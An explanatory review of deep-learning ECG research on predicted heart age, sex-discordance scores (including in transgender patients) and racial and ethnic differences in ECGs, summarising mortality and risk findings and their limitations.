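People whose ECGs predict an age older than their real age tend to die sooner, even after researchers account for real age. *The 12-lead electrocardiogram as a biomarker of biological age* (2021) followed 25,144 Mayo primary care patients for an average of 12 years, excluding anyone with coronary artery disease, stroke or atrial fibrillation. Patients whose predicted age was at least one standard deviation above their real age had higher mortality than those whose two ages were close, and patients whose predicted age was at least one standard deviation below their real age had lower mortality.

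Later studies include *Electrocardiogram-Based Heart Age Estimation by a Deep Learning Model Provides More Information* and *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* (Vijayakumar, Wilsgaard and colleagues, 2026). The second applied three networks to 7,108 people in Tromsø, Norway. The hazard ratios in the table compare death rates and are all adjusted for age and sex. A ratio of 1.4 means a death rate 40% higher.

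| Study | People | Comparison | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | German general population | Gap above 8 years vs within 8 | 1.41 (1.27–1.57) |
| Berger and colleagues | Brazilian patients | Gap of 8 years or more vs within 8 | 2.08 (1.93–2.24) |
| *Electrocardiogram-Based Heart Age Estimation* | 38,764 patients | Gap above 7 years vs within 7 | 1.61 (1.23–2.12) |
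| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Norwegian general population | Each extra standard deviation, about 7.5 years | 1.20 to 1.27, depending on the network |

Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis with a pooled hazard ratio of 1.62. Their own figure is higher, but it is less independent than the others because they trained their network partly on the same Brazilian data. However, each patient's estimate came from a version of the network that was not trained on that patient's data.

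The tilt with age does not explain these results. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with an age-corrected gap, the hazard ratio per standard deviation fell only from 1.30 to 1.26. Even that drop occurred because the corrected gap varies less between people, so one standard deviation covers fewer years. Adjusting for age works less well when a study groups people by a fixed cut-off, because a raw gap of eight years is common at 30 but rare at 85.

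For an individual patient, however, the gap adds little to what a doctor already knows. In the Brazilian data, age and sex alone predicted death with a C-index of 0.795, and adding the gap raised it to 0.799. The older Brazilian network reached 0.803, although it estimated age less accurately in most of the datasets Berger and colleagues tested. Greater accuracy does not necessarily make the gap more useful, because a network that estimated age perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero, and the gap could no longer distinguish healthy patients from sick ones.

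Repeated ECGs may help. Hempel and colleagues studied about 3,200 people who had two ECGs five to six years apart. The hazard ratio was 1.43 for people whose second ECG looked more than eight years older than they were, and 1.65 for those whose ECGs looked too old both times. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. People with a large gap between ECG age and actual age were also more likely to develop atrial fibrillation and heart failure later, but not clearly more likely to have a heart attack.

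The gap between ECG age and actual age can also be misleading. In the UK Biobank, people who had had a stroke or heart attack had gaps about 1.5 years higher than others of the same age and sex. But in an Austrian population study, Berger and colleagues found lower gaps in such people than in healthy people matched for age and sex. They suggest that medication may make the ECG look younger, or that damage to one part of the heart does not resemble ageing. Either way, a young-looking ECG would be a poor reason to worry less about a patient with known heart disease.

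### Genes that make an ECG look older

Some people may have an older-looking ECG because of their genes. Libiseller-Egger and colleagues tested 6.4 million common DNA variants in 34,432 UK Biobank volunteers to see which were associated with the gap, after adjusting for age and sex. They found strong evidence of an association in eight regions of the genome. One contains *TTN*, the gene for a protein that gives muscle its elasticity, and another contains *SCN5A*, which encodes part of a sodium channel in heart muscle. Common variants together accounted for about 12% of the variation in the gap.

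The results overlapped little with genes linked to long life or to the length of telomeres, the chromosome caps that shorten with age. The gap therefore seems to concern the heart more than ageing in general. Earlier research found that most of the leading variants also affect the shape of the ECG. A variant that slows conduction slightly from birth could make someone's ECG look older throughout life without making the heart age any faster. If such a variant were more common in one population than another, the average gap would differ between them even if their health did not. The genetic study could not test this because about 93% of its participants were white British.

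### Heart age without deep learning

A simpler method calculates heart age from measurements that doctors can check, so they can see why a patient's heart age is high. Lindow and colleagues studied 1,682 healthy volunteers, 305 people with risk factors such as high blood pressure, and 784 patients with heart disease. Their formula is a weighted sum of a person's real age and about ten ECG measurements. They fitted it in the healthy volunteers to reproduce the heart age from an earlier method that required a five-minute recording. For a man, a P wave 20 milliseconds longer adds 5.8 years to his heart age, and a heart rate ten beats per minute faster adds 2.4 years.

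The average gap was 0.0 years in the healthy group, 7.4 in those with risk factors and 14.3 in those with heart disease. The zero is expected because the researchers fitted the formula to the healthy group. Close agreement with real age is an achievement for a neural network, but not for this formula, which uses real age as an input. The larger gaps in the other two groups are more informative, though those groups were also 16 to 20 years older on average than the healthy volunteers, and the study had no separate test set.

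So far, the method seems to predict outcomes only modestly well. *Advanced electrocardiography heart age* tested a version that also works in patients with abnormal rhythms, using data from 731 people referred for a heart scan. Those with a gap of ten years or more had twice the rate of death or hospital admission for heart failure. The C-index was 0.58, not far above chance.

Lindow and colleagues argue that a heart age is meaningful only if healthy people define what is normal, and they call training on patients "a major flaw" of the neural networks. A network trained on hospital records learns what a typical patient's ECG looks like at each age, including the effects of a typical amount of disease. It might then predict an age of 70 for a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, because high blood pressure is common among patients of that age.

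### Whose ageing counts as normal

The same reasoning applies to race, ethnicity and country. If a network learns normal ageing mostly from one population, it may misread harmless differences in another as faster or slower ageing. In the 2021 Mayo mortality study, 95% of patients were white. Vijayakumar and colleagues warn that the networks they compared, from Minnesota and from Utrecht in the Netherlands, were also trained mostly on white patients and might perform worse in other groups.

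Berger and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained one network on only a general population sample from Austria, and another on 11 public datasets from four continents. The table shows each network's average gap, in years, for people from six datasets.

| Dataset | Country | Mean age | Gap, Austrian-trained network | Gap, globally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | Brazil | 53 | +6.0 | −0.9 |
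| Shaoxing | China | 60 | −10.4 | −1.2 |
| Ningbo | China | 58 | −8.7 | +0.6 |
| Georgia | United States | 61 | −7.1 | −1.3 |
| PTB-XL | Germany | 60 | −6.5 | −0.7 |
| LEAD | Austria | 38 | −0.7 | +4.0 |

The Austrian-trained network underestimates the age of Chinese hospital patients by nine to ten years, and it is hard to believe that their hearts are really that much younger. Ethnicity is probably not the main reason, because the network also underestimates the age of German patients by 6.5 years. The Austrians in the training data were about 20 years younger than most of these patients, so the pull of predictions towards the mean age of the training data would produce much of the effect. Equipment and recording length also matter. In 74 Russian recordings from 32 people, the same network overestimated age by 78 years on average, which must be a technical failure.

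Global training nearly removed the differences, except in Austria. The Austrians were about 15 years younger than the Brazilian patients who supplied most of the training data. The gap changes by 0.25 years per year of age, so the age difference alone would give the Austrians an average gap of nearly +4 years. Without an age correction, someone could mistake this gap for poor heart health in Austria.

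Variety in the training data helped even when the amount was the same. When Berger and colleagues cut the global training set to the size of the Austrian one, the network trained on it had an average error across all the datasets 5.3 years lower than that of the network trained only on Austrians. On Austrians, however, its error was 13.2 years, compared with 7.5 for the Austrian network and 7.9 for the network trained on the full global set. A small mixed dataset may therefore give less accurate predictions for a particular population than that population's own data would.

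In the Norwegian study, a person's predicted age depended heavily on which network was used. The three networks put the average participant 3.4, 4.4 and 6.1 years below their real age. The participants were older than the training patients, but by the formula above this explains only about 1.4 years of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect good health, because the study excluded people with a previous heart attack or stroke, while the networks were trained on hospital patients. For any one person, two networks could easily disagree by several years, and about 5% of the differences between networks were more than nine years away from the average difference.

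Neither study compared racial or ethnic groups directly. A proper test would compare the average gaps of healthy people from each group, matched for age and sex and recorded on the same equipment. It would then follow them to see whether a given gap predicts the same risk of death in each group. The Brazilian network's similar accuracy in Germany does not show whether average gaps differ between groups, because a network could add five years to everyone in one country without changing the correlation between predicted and real age there.

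There is more evidence on sex, but it is inconsistent. In the UK Biobank, the Mayo network gave women gaps about half a year higher than those of men the same age. *Association of lifestyle with deep learning predicted electrocardiographic age*, which analysed 44,094 people from the same study, found the opposite. Women made up 59% of the third with the youngest-looking ECGs and 44% of the third with the oldest-looking. In Germany, Hempel and colleagues also found that women made up 66% of people whose ECGs looked more than eight years too young, and 40% of those whose ECGs looked too old. Whether women's hearts appear older or younger than men's may therefore depend on the network.

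## Predicting sex, and people whose ECG does not match their recorded sex

As with age, hospitals already record their patients' sex, so a network's errors are more interesting than its correct predictions. If a network gives a woman's ECG a high probability of being male, the cause may be chance, a mistake in her record or something unusual about her heart. In several recent studies, women with male-looking ECGs had a higher risk of heart disease than other women. Most of the evidence shows no similar pattern in men with female-looking ECGs.

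### How well networks predict sex

The Mayo network that Attia and colleagues trained to predict sex had an AUC of 0.97. It was right for 90.4% of the 275,056 test patients and wrong for about 26,000. It was about as accurate for women (90.6%) as for men (90.3%).

Many of the errors came from ECGs that the network gave a male probability near 0.5. When the researchers excluded the tenth of ECGs with probabilities between 0.31 and 0.69, accuracy rose to 94.3%. Excluding the fifth between 0.17 and 0.83 raised it to 96.8%. These figures imply that the network was right only about 65% of the time within that fifth, and that it misclassified about 7,000 of the remaining people while giving the wrong sex a probability of at least 0.83.

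Accuracy was 93% in patients under 45 and 89% in those over 55. Attia and colleagues suggest that changes in hormone levels make older men and women harder to tell apart, and that heart disease, which is more common in old age, may also contribute.

No single measurement predicted sex nearly as well as the network. In a separate group of 35,000 people, the duration of the QRS complex was the most informative, with an AUC of 0.683. The QTc interval, the area of the T wave in V4 and two features of the P wave did worse. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* points to the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike within the QRS complex, as another clue.

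Diagnostic networks may already detect a patient's sex from the tracing. Attia and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding age and sex to the ECG did not improve detection of a low ejection fraction.

### Why women's and men's ECGs differ

On average, women have a faster heart rate, shorter PR and QRS intervals, a longer QT interval and smaller voltages than men. Anatomy probably explains part of these differences, since men tend to have larger hearts with more muscle, and a larger ventricle takes longer to activate.

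Hormones seem to explain most of the sex difference in the QT interval. Grouthier, Matamala and colleagues (2025), in *Transgender-Affirming Hormone Therapies, QT Prolongation, and Cardiac Repolarization*, report that QTc is 10 to 20 milliseconds longer in women than in men, but only from puberty to menopause. Testosterone reduces the calcium current that flows into heart cells early in their electrical recovery, and may increase the potassium currents that flow out later. Both effects speed up recovery, which shortens the QT interval. Adel, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation of electrocardiographic characteristics and interval changes in transgender patients*, describe a small study of heart transplants that also supports this explanation. When the donor and recipient were of different sexes, the QTc of the transplanted heart gradually came to match the recipient's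 sex.

The ST segment may differ for similar reasons. Brugada syndrome, which raises the ST segment in the right-sided chest leads and can cause cardiac arrest, is more common in men. Grouthier and colleagues cite the case of a transgender man in his 60s who developed the Brugada pattern and had a cardiac arrest after starting testosterone. The pattern disappeared when his testosterone returned to normal.

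### What hormone therapy changes

Studying people before and after they start hormone therapy can separate the effects of hormones from those of anatomy more directly. Grouthier and colleagues followed transgender patients at a hospital in Bordeaux, including 18 transgender men (recorded female at birth) who started testosterone and 15 transgender women (recorded male at birth) who started feminising therapy. The researchers took ECGs before treatment and again between one month and two years after it began.

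| Measurement | Trans men, before | Trans men, after | Trans women, before | Trans women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTc (mean) | 399 ms | 382 ms | 379 ms | 398 ms |
| Height of the T wave (median) | 824 µV | 1,074 µV | 1,058 µV | 874 µV |
| QRS duration (mean) | 93 ms | 94 ms | 99 ms | 98 ms |

The QTc and the T wave reached the values typical of the other group before treatment, but QRS duration did not change. Recovery after each beat therefore seems to depend on current hormone levels, while the time the ventricles take to activate probably depends more on the size and structure of the heart. Testosterone had the clearest link to QTc. Higher levels went with a shorter QTc in both groups, even after the researchers accounted for age and drugs that affect the QT interval.

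If the Mayo network uses both kinds of feature, hormone therapy should move its output only part of the way. Adel and colleagues found this when they applied the network to ECGs from transgender patients at the Mayo Clinic. In 46 transgender women with ECGs from before and after the start of therapy, the average probability of a male ECG fell from 0.88 to 0.59. In 18 transgender men, it rose from 0.24 to 0.45. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.39 after treatment, so some people's ECGs changed far more than others'.

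The study has no comparison group of people who did not take hormones, so ageing or illness could account for some of the change. The PR interval lengthened in transgender women, which is a reason for caution because women usually have a shorter PR interval than men and the interval also lengthens with age. It did not change in Bordeaux. Adel and colleagues had no information on hormone levels, how long patients had been on treatment or why each patient needed an ECG.

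### The Wake Forest sex index

If hormones, body size and age all affect how male or female an ECG looks, a scale may describe the ECG better than two categories. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) built such a scale from about 3.6 million ECGs at Wake Forest, a medical centre in North Carolina. They trained a network to predict recorded sex, then ranked its outputs from most female to most male. A person's index is the share of test ECGs with an output equal to or below their own, so an index of 0.70 means that 70% of the test ECGs looked equally or more female.

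The network's AUC was 0.947 overall and was similar across racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | AUC | Average index, women | Average index, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.948 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.939 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Asian | 0.939 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| American Indian | 0.938 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic | 0.964 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The average index varies more than the AUC does. If a clinic flagged every woman whose index exceeded a fixed value, it would probably flag a larger share of Black women than of Hispanic women, even if the two groups were equally healthy. Age differences may explain some of this variation, because the comparison does not adjust for age.

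The AUC was 0.916 on 45,152 ECGs from two Chinese hospitals. This was not significantly lower than the 0.939 for Asian patients at Wake Forest, but the Wake Forest group had only a few hundred ECGs, too few to rule out a real drop.

Men's and women's average scores on the index also get closer with age. Women averaged 0.20 at ages 18 to 29 and 0.30 from age 60, while men went from 0.76 to 0.70. This fits the Mayo network's lower accuracy in older patients. Underweight people of both sexes scored closer to the middle than people of normal weight.

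Karabayir and colleagues then tested whether the index predicts illness better than recorded sex does. In a standard regression that also included age and race, the index did no better, and the AUC for death within a year was 0.67 with either one. More flexible machine-learning models improved when they used the index, with the AUC for death rising from 0.67 to 0.72. However, the only other inputs were age and race, so almost any information from the ECG might have helped.

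For heart failure, the most useful measure was the distance of the index from 0.5. Karabayir and colleagues call this distance the sex discordance index, but it does not measure a mismatch with recorded sex, since a woman with an index of 0.1 and a woman with an index of 0.9 both get 0.4. They estimated that the odds of heart failure within a year were roughly half as high at either end of the scale as in the middle. An ECG that is ambiguous about sex seems to be a warning sign in itself, possibly because disease blurs the usual differences between men's and women's ECGs.

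### Women whose ECGs look male

A group at Imperial College London measured this mismatch in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the identification of a sex-related cardiovascular risk continuum* (2025). A network outputs a number from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and the sex discordance score is the distance between that number and the person's recorded sex. If the output is 0.7, a woman's score is 0.7 and a man's is 0.3.

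The researchers trained the network on half of 1,163,401 ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and tested it on another 40%. They also tested it on 42,386 ECGs from the UK Biobank. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.943 in Boston and 0.971 among the healthier UK Biobank volunteers.

Illness can distort an ECG and cause a network to predict the wrong sex, in which case a high score would merely be a sign of illness. The researchers therefore looked separately at Boston outpatients with normal ECGs. The table gives hazard ratios for cardiovascular death in people with higher scores. The figures for the whole Boston group come from Contemporary OB/GYN's *AI-enhanced ECG identifies increased heart disease risk in women* (2025).

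| People | Women (95% interval) | Men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston outpatients with normal ECGs | 1.78 (1.18–2.70) | 1.00 (0.63–1.58) |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) | 0.98 (0.80–1.20) |
| Whole Boston group | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Among healthier people, a high score was associated with higher risk in women but not in men. The intervals for the two sexes overlap, and a rough calculation from them suggests that neither group alone firmly establishes a difference (p is about 0.07 in Boston and 0.05 in the UK Biobank), but the two together make chance an unlikely explanation. In the whole Boston group, which included many seriously ill patients, a high score was associated with higher risk in both sexes, as one would expect if disease causes some of the mismatches.

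Women with higher scores had heavier left ventricles, larger heart chambers, more muscle and a lower percentage of body fat. In Boston, they were also more likely to develop heart failure or have a heart attack later. A larger heart could result from early disease or be a harmless part of having a larger, more muscular body, but the link with cardiovascular death suggests that it is not always harmless.

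Researchers at Severance Hospital in Seoul found a similar pattern for atrial fibrillation. They trained their own network to predict sex from the ECG and followed people who did not yet have the arrhythmia, including 205,769 at Severance and 112,942 at a second Korean hospital. For each standard deviation increase in the discordance score, women's risk of atrial fibrillation was 28% higher at the first hospital and 32% higher at the second, after adjustment for a standard clinical risk score. In 40,525 UK Biobank volunteers, the increase in women was 23%. The Korean data showed no clear link in men.

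In the Korean study, however, the high-scoring women tended to have more fat around the heart and abdominal organs, unhealthier habits and signs of hormone imbalance. Total body fat and fat around the organs are different measures, so both descriptions could be right. But a male-looking ECG may have several causes, and they may not all carry the same risk.

### Whether the score would help women

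The Imperial researchers argue that the score could reduce the under-treatment of women. According to Rey's article for Imperial, *AI model reads ECGs to identify female patients at higher risk*, doctors and patients often assume that women have a low risk of heart disease, but women in the UK are twice as likely to die of coronary heart disease as of breast cancer. A score based on a routine test could identify women who need closer attention. If it did, a network's ability to detect sex would make care fairer. Fu Siong Ng, the study's senior author, said that many of the women identified were at higher risk than the average man. The hazard ratios above don't test that claim, because they compare women only with other women.

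The argument holds only if the score gives doctors information they could not get from the usual risk factors. The clearest estimate comes from the Korean study, where adding the score to the clinical risk score for atrial fibrillation raised the C-index in women by 0.020 to 0.026. This means the combined model correctly ordered about 20 to 26 more of every 1,000 comparable pairs of women, a real but small gain. *Cardiovascular risk prediction in women*, a 2026 review, says the discordance score performs comparably to established equations such as PREVENT, which estimates cardiovascular risk from measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Even if that is right, a score that performs as well as such an equation might add nothing to it.

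Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information*, found no clear independent contribution of sex mismatch to atrial fibrillation risk. They studied 39,478 UK Biobank volunteers, 533 of whom developed atrial fibrillation. After they accounted for clinical risk, genetic risk and the ECG age gap, each standard deviation of sex mismatch was associated with a 4% higher risk, with an interval from 4% lower to 13% higher. The age gap remained a clear predictor.

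This does not necessarily contradict the Korean result, because Yang and colleagues analysed men and women together, and 68% of the people who developed the arrhythmia were men. If a mismatch raised the risk by 23% in women and not at all in men, the combined figure would be about 7%, well within their interval. The age gap and the mismatch may also partly measure the same damage to the heart.

Alternatively, the score may stand in for something doctors can already measure. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic 'sex discrepancy' as a predictor of atrial fibrillation recurrence* (Pantelidis, Charitakis and Oikonomou, 2025) discusses a study of patients who had undergone catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia. Atrial fibrillation returned more often in women whose ECGs the network classified as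 male (hazard ratio 1.42), but not in men whose ECGs it classified as female (1.01). The women with mismatched ECGs were also older and had larger left atria, a known risk factor for recurrence (median diameter 41 mm, compared with 38 mm in the other women). In women, the network's sex probability predicted recurrence barely better than chance, with a C-index of about 0.535, almost the same as that of left atrial diameter alone.

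The score could also do harm through false reassurance. Suppose a clinic flags the 20% of women with the highest scores, and their risk of cardiovascular death is twice that of the other women. Two-thirds of the deaths would still occur among the women it did not flag. If doctors took a typically female ECG as a sign of safety, the score could reinforce the assumption it was meant to correct. It also would not help a high-risk woman whose doctor fails to prescribe the recommended treatment. The British Heart Foundation, which funded the Imperial study, acknowledges that one test cannot remove the inequality.

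All these outcome studies are retrospective, and none gave the score to doctors to see whether women received better treatment or lived longer. Imperial planned to test the sex model in two London hospital trusts from late 2025, alongside AIRE, the same group's network for predicting future disease from an ECG. No results had appeared by early December 2026. A useful trial would compare the two models, because a network trained directly to predict disease may already use whatever makes the discordance score informative.

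### What the recorded label leaves out

A discordance score also depends on what "recorded sex" means. The Mayo network was trained on patients' self-reported sex, which had only two options. At Wake Forest, the label was the sex staff had entered into the ECG machine. Karabayir and colleagues note that this label may be wrong and may match neither a person's sex at birth nor the sex with which they identify.

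A transgender patient's discordance score depends on which sex is recorded. The transgender women in the Mayo study had an average male probability of 0.59 while on hormone therapy. A patient with that output would have a discordance score of 0.59 if recorded as female and 0.41 if recorded as male. Both scores are high, but they may reflect treatment rather than heart disease. The Boston and Seoul studies did not estimate risk separately for transgender people, so a doctor could not safely apply their hazard ratios in either case.

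Conventional risk calculators have a similar problem. Adel and colleagues describe an earlier study of transgender women in which the estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease differed significantly depending on whether doctors entered male or female. A network that reads the ECG directly would not need the patient's sex to be entered, but its training data probably included few people on hormone therapy. Nobody has shown that it would estimate their risk more accurately.

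Even less is known about intersex people, whose chromosomes, hormones or anatomy do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Karabayir and colleagues had no chromosome data, so they could not identify people with atypical chromosome patterns. Adel and colleagues included only transgender men and women, not non-binary people. None of the studies described here reports how accurate a sex network is for intersex patients, or what a mismatch would mean for them.

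Attia and colleagues suggest using sex networks to check for mistakes in the records of large studies. At the Mayo network's accuracy, most alerts would be false. If 100 of 100,000 records had the wrong sex, the network would flag about 90 of the wrong entries and about 9,600 of the correct ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would reveal a mistake. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the false alarms, but the network would still flag some people whose records are correct and whose hearts, hormones or bodies are unusual for their recorded sex. Removing these people from a study as errors would leave the next network with even less information about them.

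## Known ECG differences between racial and ethnic groups

The ECGs of healthy Black and white adults differ on average, as researchers had found decades before anyone trained a network to predict race. Black adults tend to have taller QRS complexes and higher ST segments, and they more often have inverted T waves. Some of these features are also signs of heart disease, so false alarms are more common among healthy Black people. The timing of the heartbeat differs much less, usually by a few milliseconds. Studies of athletes and of genetic ancestry have only partly explained these differences.

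### Voltages and ST segments in the ARIC study

Much of the American evidence comes from Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC), a long-running study of middle-aged adults. *Electrocardiographic findings in a healthy biracial population* (Vitelli, Crow and colleagues, 1998) compared 2,686 Black and white participants at low risk of coronary heart disease. Minor ECG abnormalities appeared in 46% of Black men and 25% of white men, and in 32% of Black women and 23% of white women. Tall R waves, raised ST segments, T-wave changes and long PR intervals were more common in Black participants, even after the researchers adjusted for risk factors such as high blood pressure.

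Black participants had larger R waves in V5 and V6 and a larger S wave in V1, which count towards the 35 mm criterion for a thickened left ventricle. A healthy person with an S wave of 14 mm and an R wave of 19 mm has a total of 33 mm. If both waves were 10% larger, the total would be 36.3 mm and the person would meet the criterion. A modest difference in average voltage can therefore put many healthy people over a fixed limit.

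A later ARIC analysis, *Race- and sex-associated differences in rate-adjusted QT, QTpeak, ST elevation* (Rautaharju, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), set upper limits of normal using 8,676 participants without cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure, diabetes or major ECG abnormalities. In leads V2 and V3, the limit for ST elevation at the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins, was 200 microvolts for Black men, 150 for white men and 100 for women of either race. An elevation of 180 microvolts (1.8 mm on paper) would therefore be normal for a Black man but high for a white man. The limit for the heart-rate-adjusted QT interval differed by sex (435 ms in men and 445 ms in women) but not by race.

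### Benign patterns that resemble disease

A raised ST segment can be harmless, but it is also the main ECG sign of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, which needs emergency treatment. *Distinctive ECG patterns in healthy black adults* (Walsh, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2019) describes six patterns that are more common in healthy Black adults than in white adults.

| Pattern | What it can resemble or signal |
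|---|---|
| High QRS voltage, sometimes with a raised ST segment | A thickened left ventricle or a heart attack |
| Raised ST segment in the front chest leads, often in men | A heart attack |
| Early repolarization: a raised J point with a notch or slur at the end of the QRS complex | A pattern that may carry a higher risk of fatal arrhythmia in white populations |
| Persistent juvenile T waves: inverted T waves in V1–V4 with a level ST segment | Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, in which fat and scar replace heart muscle |
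| Inverted T waves in V1–V4 after a raised J point, especially in athletes | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle |
| Inverted T waves in the side chest leads | Possible heart disease, which doctors should investigate |

The juvenile pattern is named after children, who often have inverted T waves in these leads because the right ventricle is still relatively dominant. In adults, it is most common in Black women. Early repolarization doesn't seem to carry the same risk in Black people as it may in white people, according to Walsh and colleagues. The last pattern differs from the others because doctors cannot assume it is harmless, even though it is more common in apparently healthy Black adults.

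Misreading these patterns can hurt patients. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* (Zheng, Ani and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors often mistake early repolarization in African Americans for a heart attack and order unnecessary procedures. It also describes an African American patient whose doctors diagnosed benign early repolarization and were late to find heart muscle disease. A rule that dismissed such patterns in every Black patient would prevent some unnecessary procedures but cause more late diagnoses.

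Some of the additional Black people who meet the voltage criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy probably do have a thickened ventricle. The Dallas Heart Study examined residents of Dallas County, Texas, with both ECGs and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. In *Association of African Ancestry with Electrocardiographic Voltage and Concentric Left Ventricular Hypertrophy* (Alame, Garg and colleagues, 2018), Black participants had higher voltages than white participants and thicker left ventricles on MRI.

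### How much the groups overlap

The largest of these comparisons comes from ELSA-Brasil, a study of adults in six Brazilian cities. *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease* covers 11,985 people, all recorded on the same model of machine. The table gives medians in milliseconds for white and Black participants, followed in brackets by the range that contains the middle 96% of people.

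| Measurement | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 156 (114–208) | 160 (118–216) | 164 (118–216) | 166 (124–225) |
| QRS duration | 86 (70–106) | 84 (70–104) | 92 (74–114) | 92 (72–112) |
| QTc | 421 (389–459) | 420 (385–462) | 411 (381–453) | 409 (374–453) |

The medians for Brown participants were all within 2 ms of those for white participants of the same sex. Even so, 13 of the study's 16 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant. The study included nearly 12,000 people, enough to detect differences far too small to matter for any one patient. For example, the PR interval was 4 ms longer in Black women than in white women, but it varied by almost 100 ms within each group.

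The AUC is one measure of this overlap. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the ranges in the table imply that a randomly chosen Black woman has a longer PR interval than a randomly chosen white woman about 55% of the time, an AUC of about 0.55. Her QRS complex is shorter about 57% of the time, while a woman's is shorter than a man's about 68% of the time. Nobody could reliably tell a person's race from any one of these intervals, so a network that predicts race must combine many small differences or use other features of the tracing.

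The Brazilian researchers concluded that self-reported race had no significant influence on the ECG. Their data support this for the timing of the heartbeat, but they did not report wave heights or ST levels, where ARIC found clear differences. They also excluded people with major ECG abnormalities, including some isolated changes in the ST segment and T wave, which may have removed some healthy people with the patterns that Walsh and colleagues describe. The researchers warn that the boundaries between white, Brown and Black are hard to draw in a country with so much mixed ancestry.

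Other measurements can separate groups somewhat better. *Comparison of Spatial QRS-T Angle in Different Healthy Racial Groups* (Clark and Macfarlane, 2016) compares the angle between the heart's main directions of electrical activation and recovery. A wide angle predicts a higher risk of cardiac death. The angle averaged 57° in Scottish women and 42° in Nigerian women, with standard deviations of 25° and 23°. From these figures, a randomly chosen Scottish woman would have a wider angle than a randomly chosen Nigerian woman about 67% of the time. The averages for Scottish and Nigerian men were almost the same, at 69° and 67°. The study did not adjust for height, weight or the position of the heart in the chest, which can all affect the angle.

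### Asian patients

ECGs differ among the populations grouped as "Asian." Clark and Macfarlane found an average angle of 59° in Taiwanese men and 71° in Indian men, a larger difference than between Scottish and Nigerian men. *Racial differences in the ECG* (2014), which drew on the same four countries, found that ST segments in V2 were higher in both Taiwanese and Nigerian men than in Scottish men, so a raised ST segment is not distinctive of Black men.

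*Racial differences in electrocardiographic characteristics and prognostic significance in Whites versus Asians* (Santhanakrishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,972 people in Singapore with 2,677 white Americans in the Framingham Heart Study. The average age was 66 in both groups, and nobody had a history of heart attack or heart failure. After adjustment for other factors, the PR interval was 5 ms longer in Asian men than in white men and 7 ms longer in Asian women than in white women. The QT interval was 6 ms shorter in Asian men but 4 ms longer in Asian women.

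The Singaporeans also had higher odds of meeting the ECG criteria for a thickened left ventricle, about 3.6 times as high in men and 1.9 times in women. This difference was unlikely to be harmless, because Singaporeans who met the criteria had 2.7 times the death rate of those who did not, compared with 1.3 times among the white Americans. If doctors raised the voltage limit for Asian patients to reduce positive results, they might miss people at risk. However, each group came from a different country and study, so differences in health care or recording methods could explain part of these results.

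Body size may explain some of the differences in South Asian people. In *P wave indices, heart rate variability and anthropometry*, a study of healthy adults, the median QRS duration was 78 ms in South Asian men and 84 ms in white European men, and 74 ms and 76 ms in the corresponding groups of women. The South Asian participants were shorter and lighter and had less lean mass, and a smaller heart takes less time to activate. Their PR interval was not longer than in the white Europeans, unlike in the Singapore comparison.

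Inverted T waves may also be a normal variation in some Asian women. *Electrocardiographic and Echocardiographic Insights From a Prospective Registry of Asian Elite Athletes* describes 150 athletes in Singapore, 88% of them Chinese. By international standards, 6.7% had an abnormal ECG, mostly because of inverted T waves beyond V2. These occurred in seven of the 75 women (9.3%), a small sample. Ultrasound showed no structural abnormality in any of the athletes.

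### Athletes, geography and sport

Many studies of race and the ECG involve athletes because teams screen them to prevent sudden cardiac death. Training enlarges the heart and changes the tracing, which makes normal variation harder to distinguish from disease. *The Impact of Ethnicity on Athlete ECG Interpretation* found inverted T waves in 2.6% to 22.8% of Black athletes, depending on the study, and in up to 5.0% of white athletes. It found raised ST segments in 11% to 85% of Black athletes and 1% to 61% of white athletes. These wide ranges suggest that the results depend heavily on which athletes are studied and which definitions are used.

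The 2017 international criteria for reading athletes' ECGs make one exception based on race, treating inverted T waves in V1–V4 as normal in Black athletes if a dome-shaped, raised ST segment comes first. Even with this exception, the criteria wrongly flag 3.3% of Black athletes and 1.4% of white athletes, according to *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology*, a 2025 review of 47 studies. In Major League Soccer, 13.0% of Black players and 6.4% of white players had abnormal ECGs, but further tests found no underlying heart disease. Loosening the criteria would be risky, because the review also reports that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is more common and more often fatal in Black athletes.

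The review argues that geographic origin explains more of the variation between athletes than race does. The ECG pattern covered by the international exception appeared in 1.8% of Black male soccer players in Brazil, 9.3% of Black women in US professional basketball and 30% of male athletes in Ghana. Inverted T waves in the lower leads were also more common in West and Middle African athletes (3.6% to 8.5%) than in African American, Caribbean, North African or South American ones (0.5% to 2.0%).

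ECG findings also vary with sport, training and sex. Among American football players, Black athletes met the voltage criteria for a thickened ventricle more often than white athletes did, but in a large study of soccer players, white athletes met them more often. In Nigeria, 11% of adolescent student athletes met the criteria, compared with about 64% of elite athletes. In Ghana, 8% of female soccer players had abnormal ECGs, compared with 23.3% of male players.

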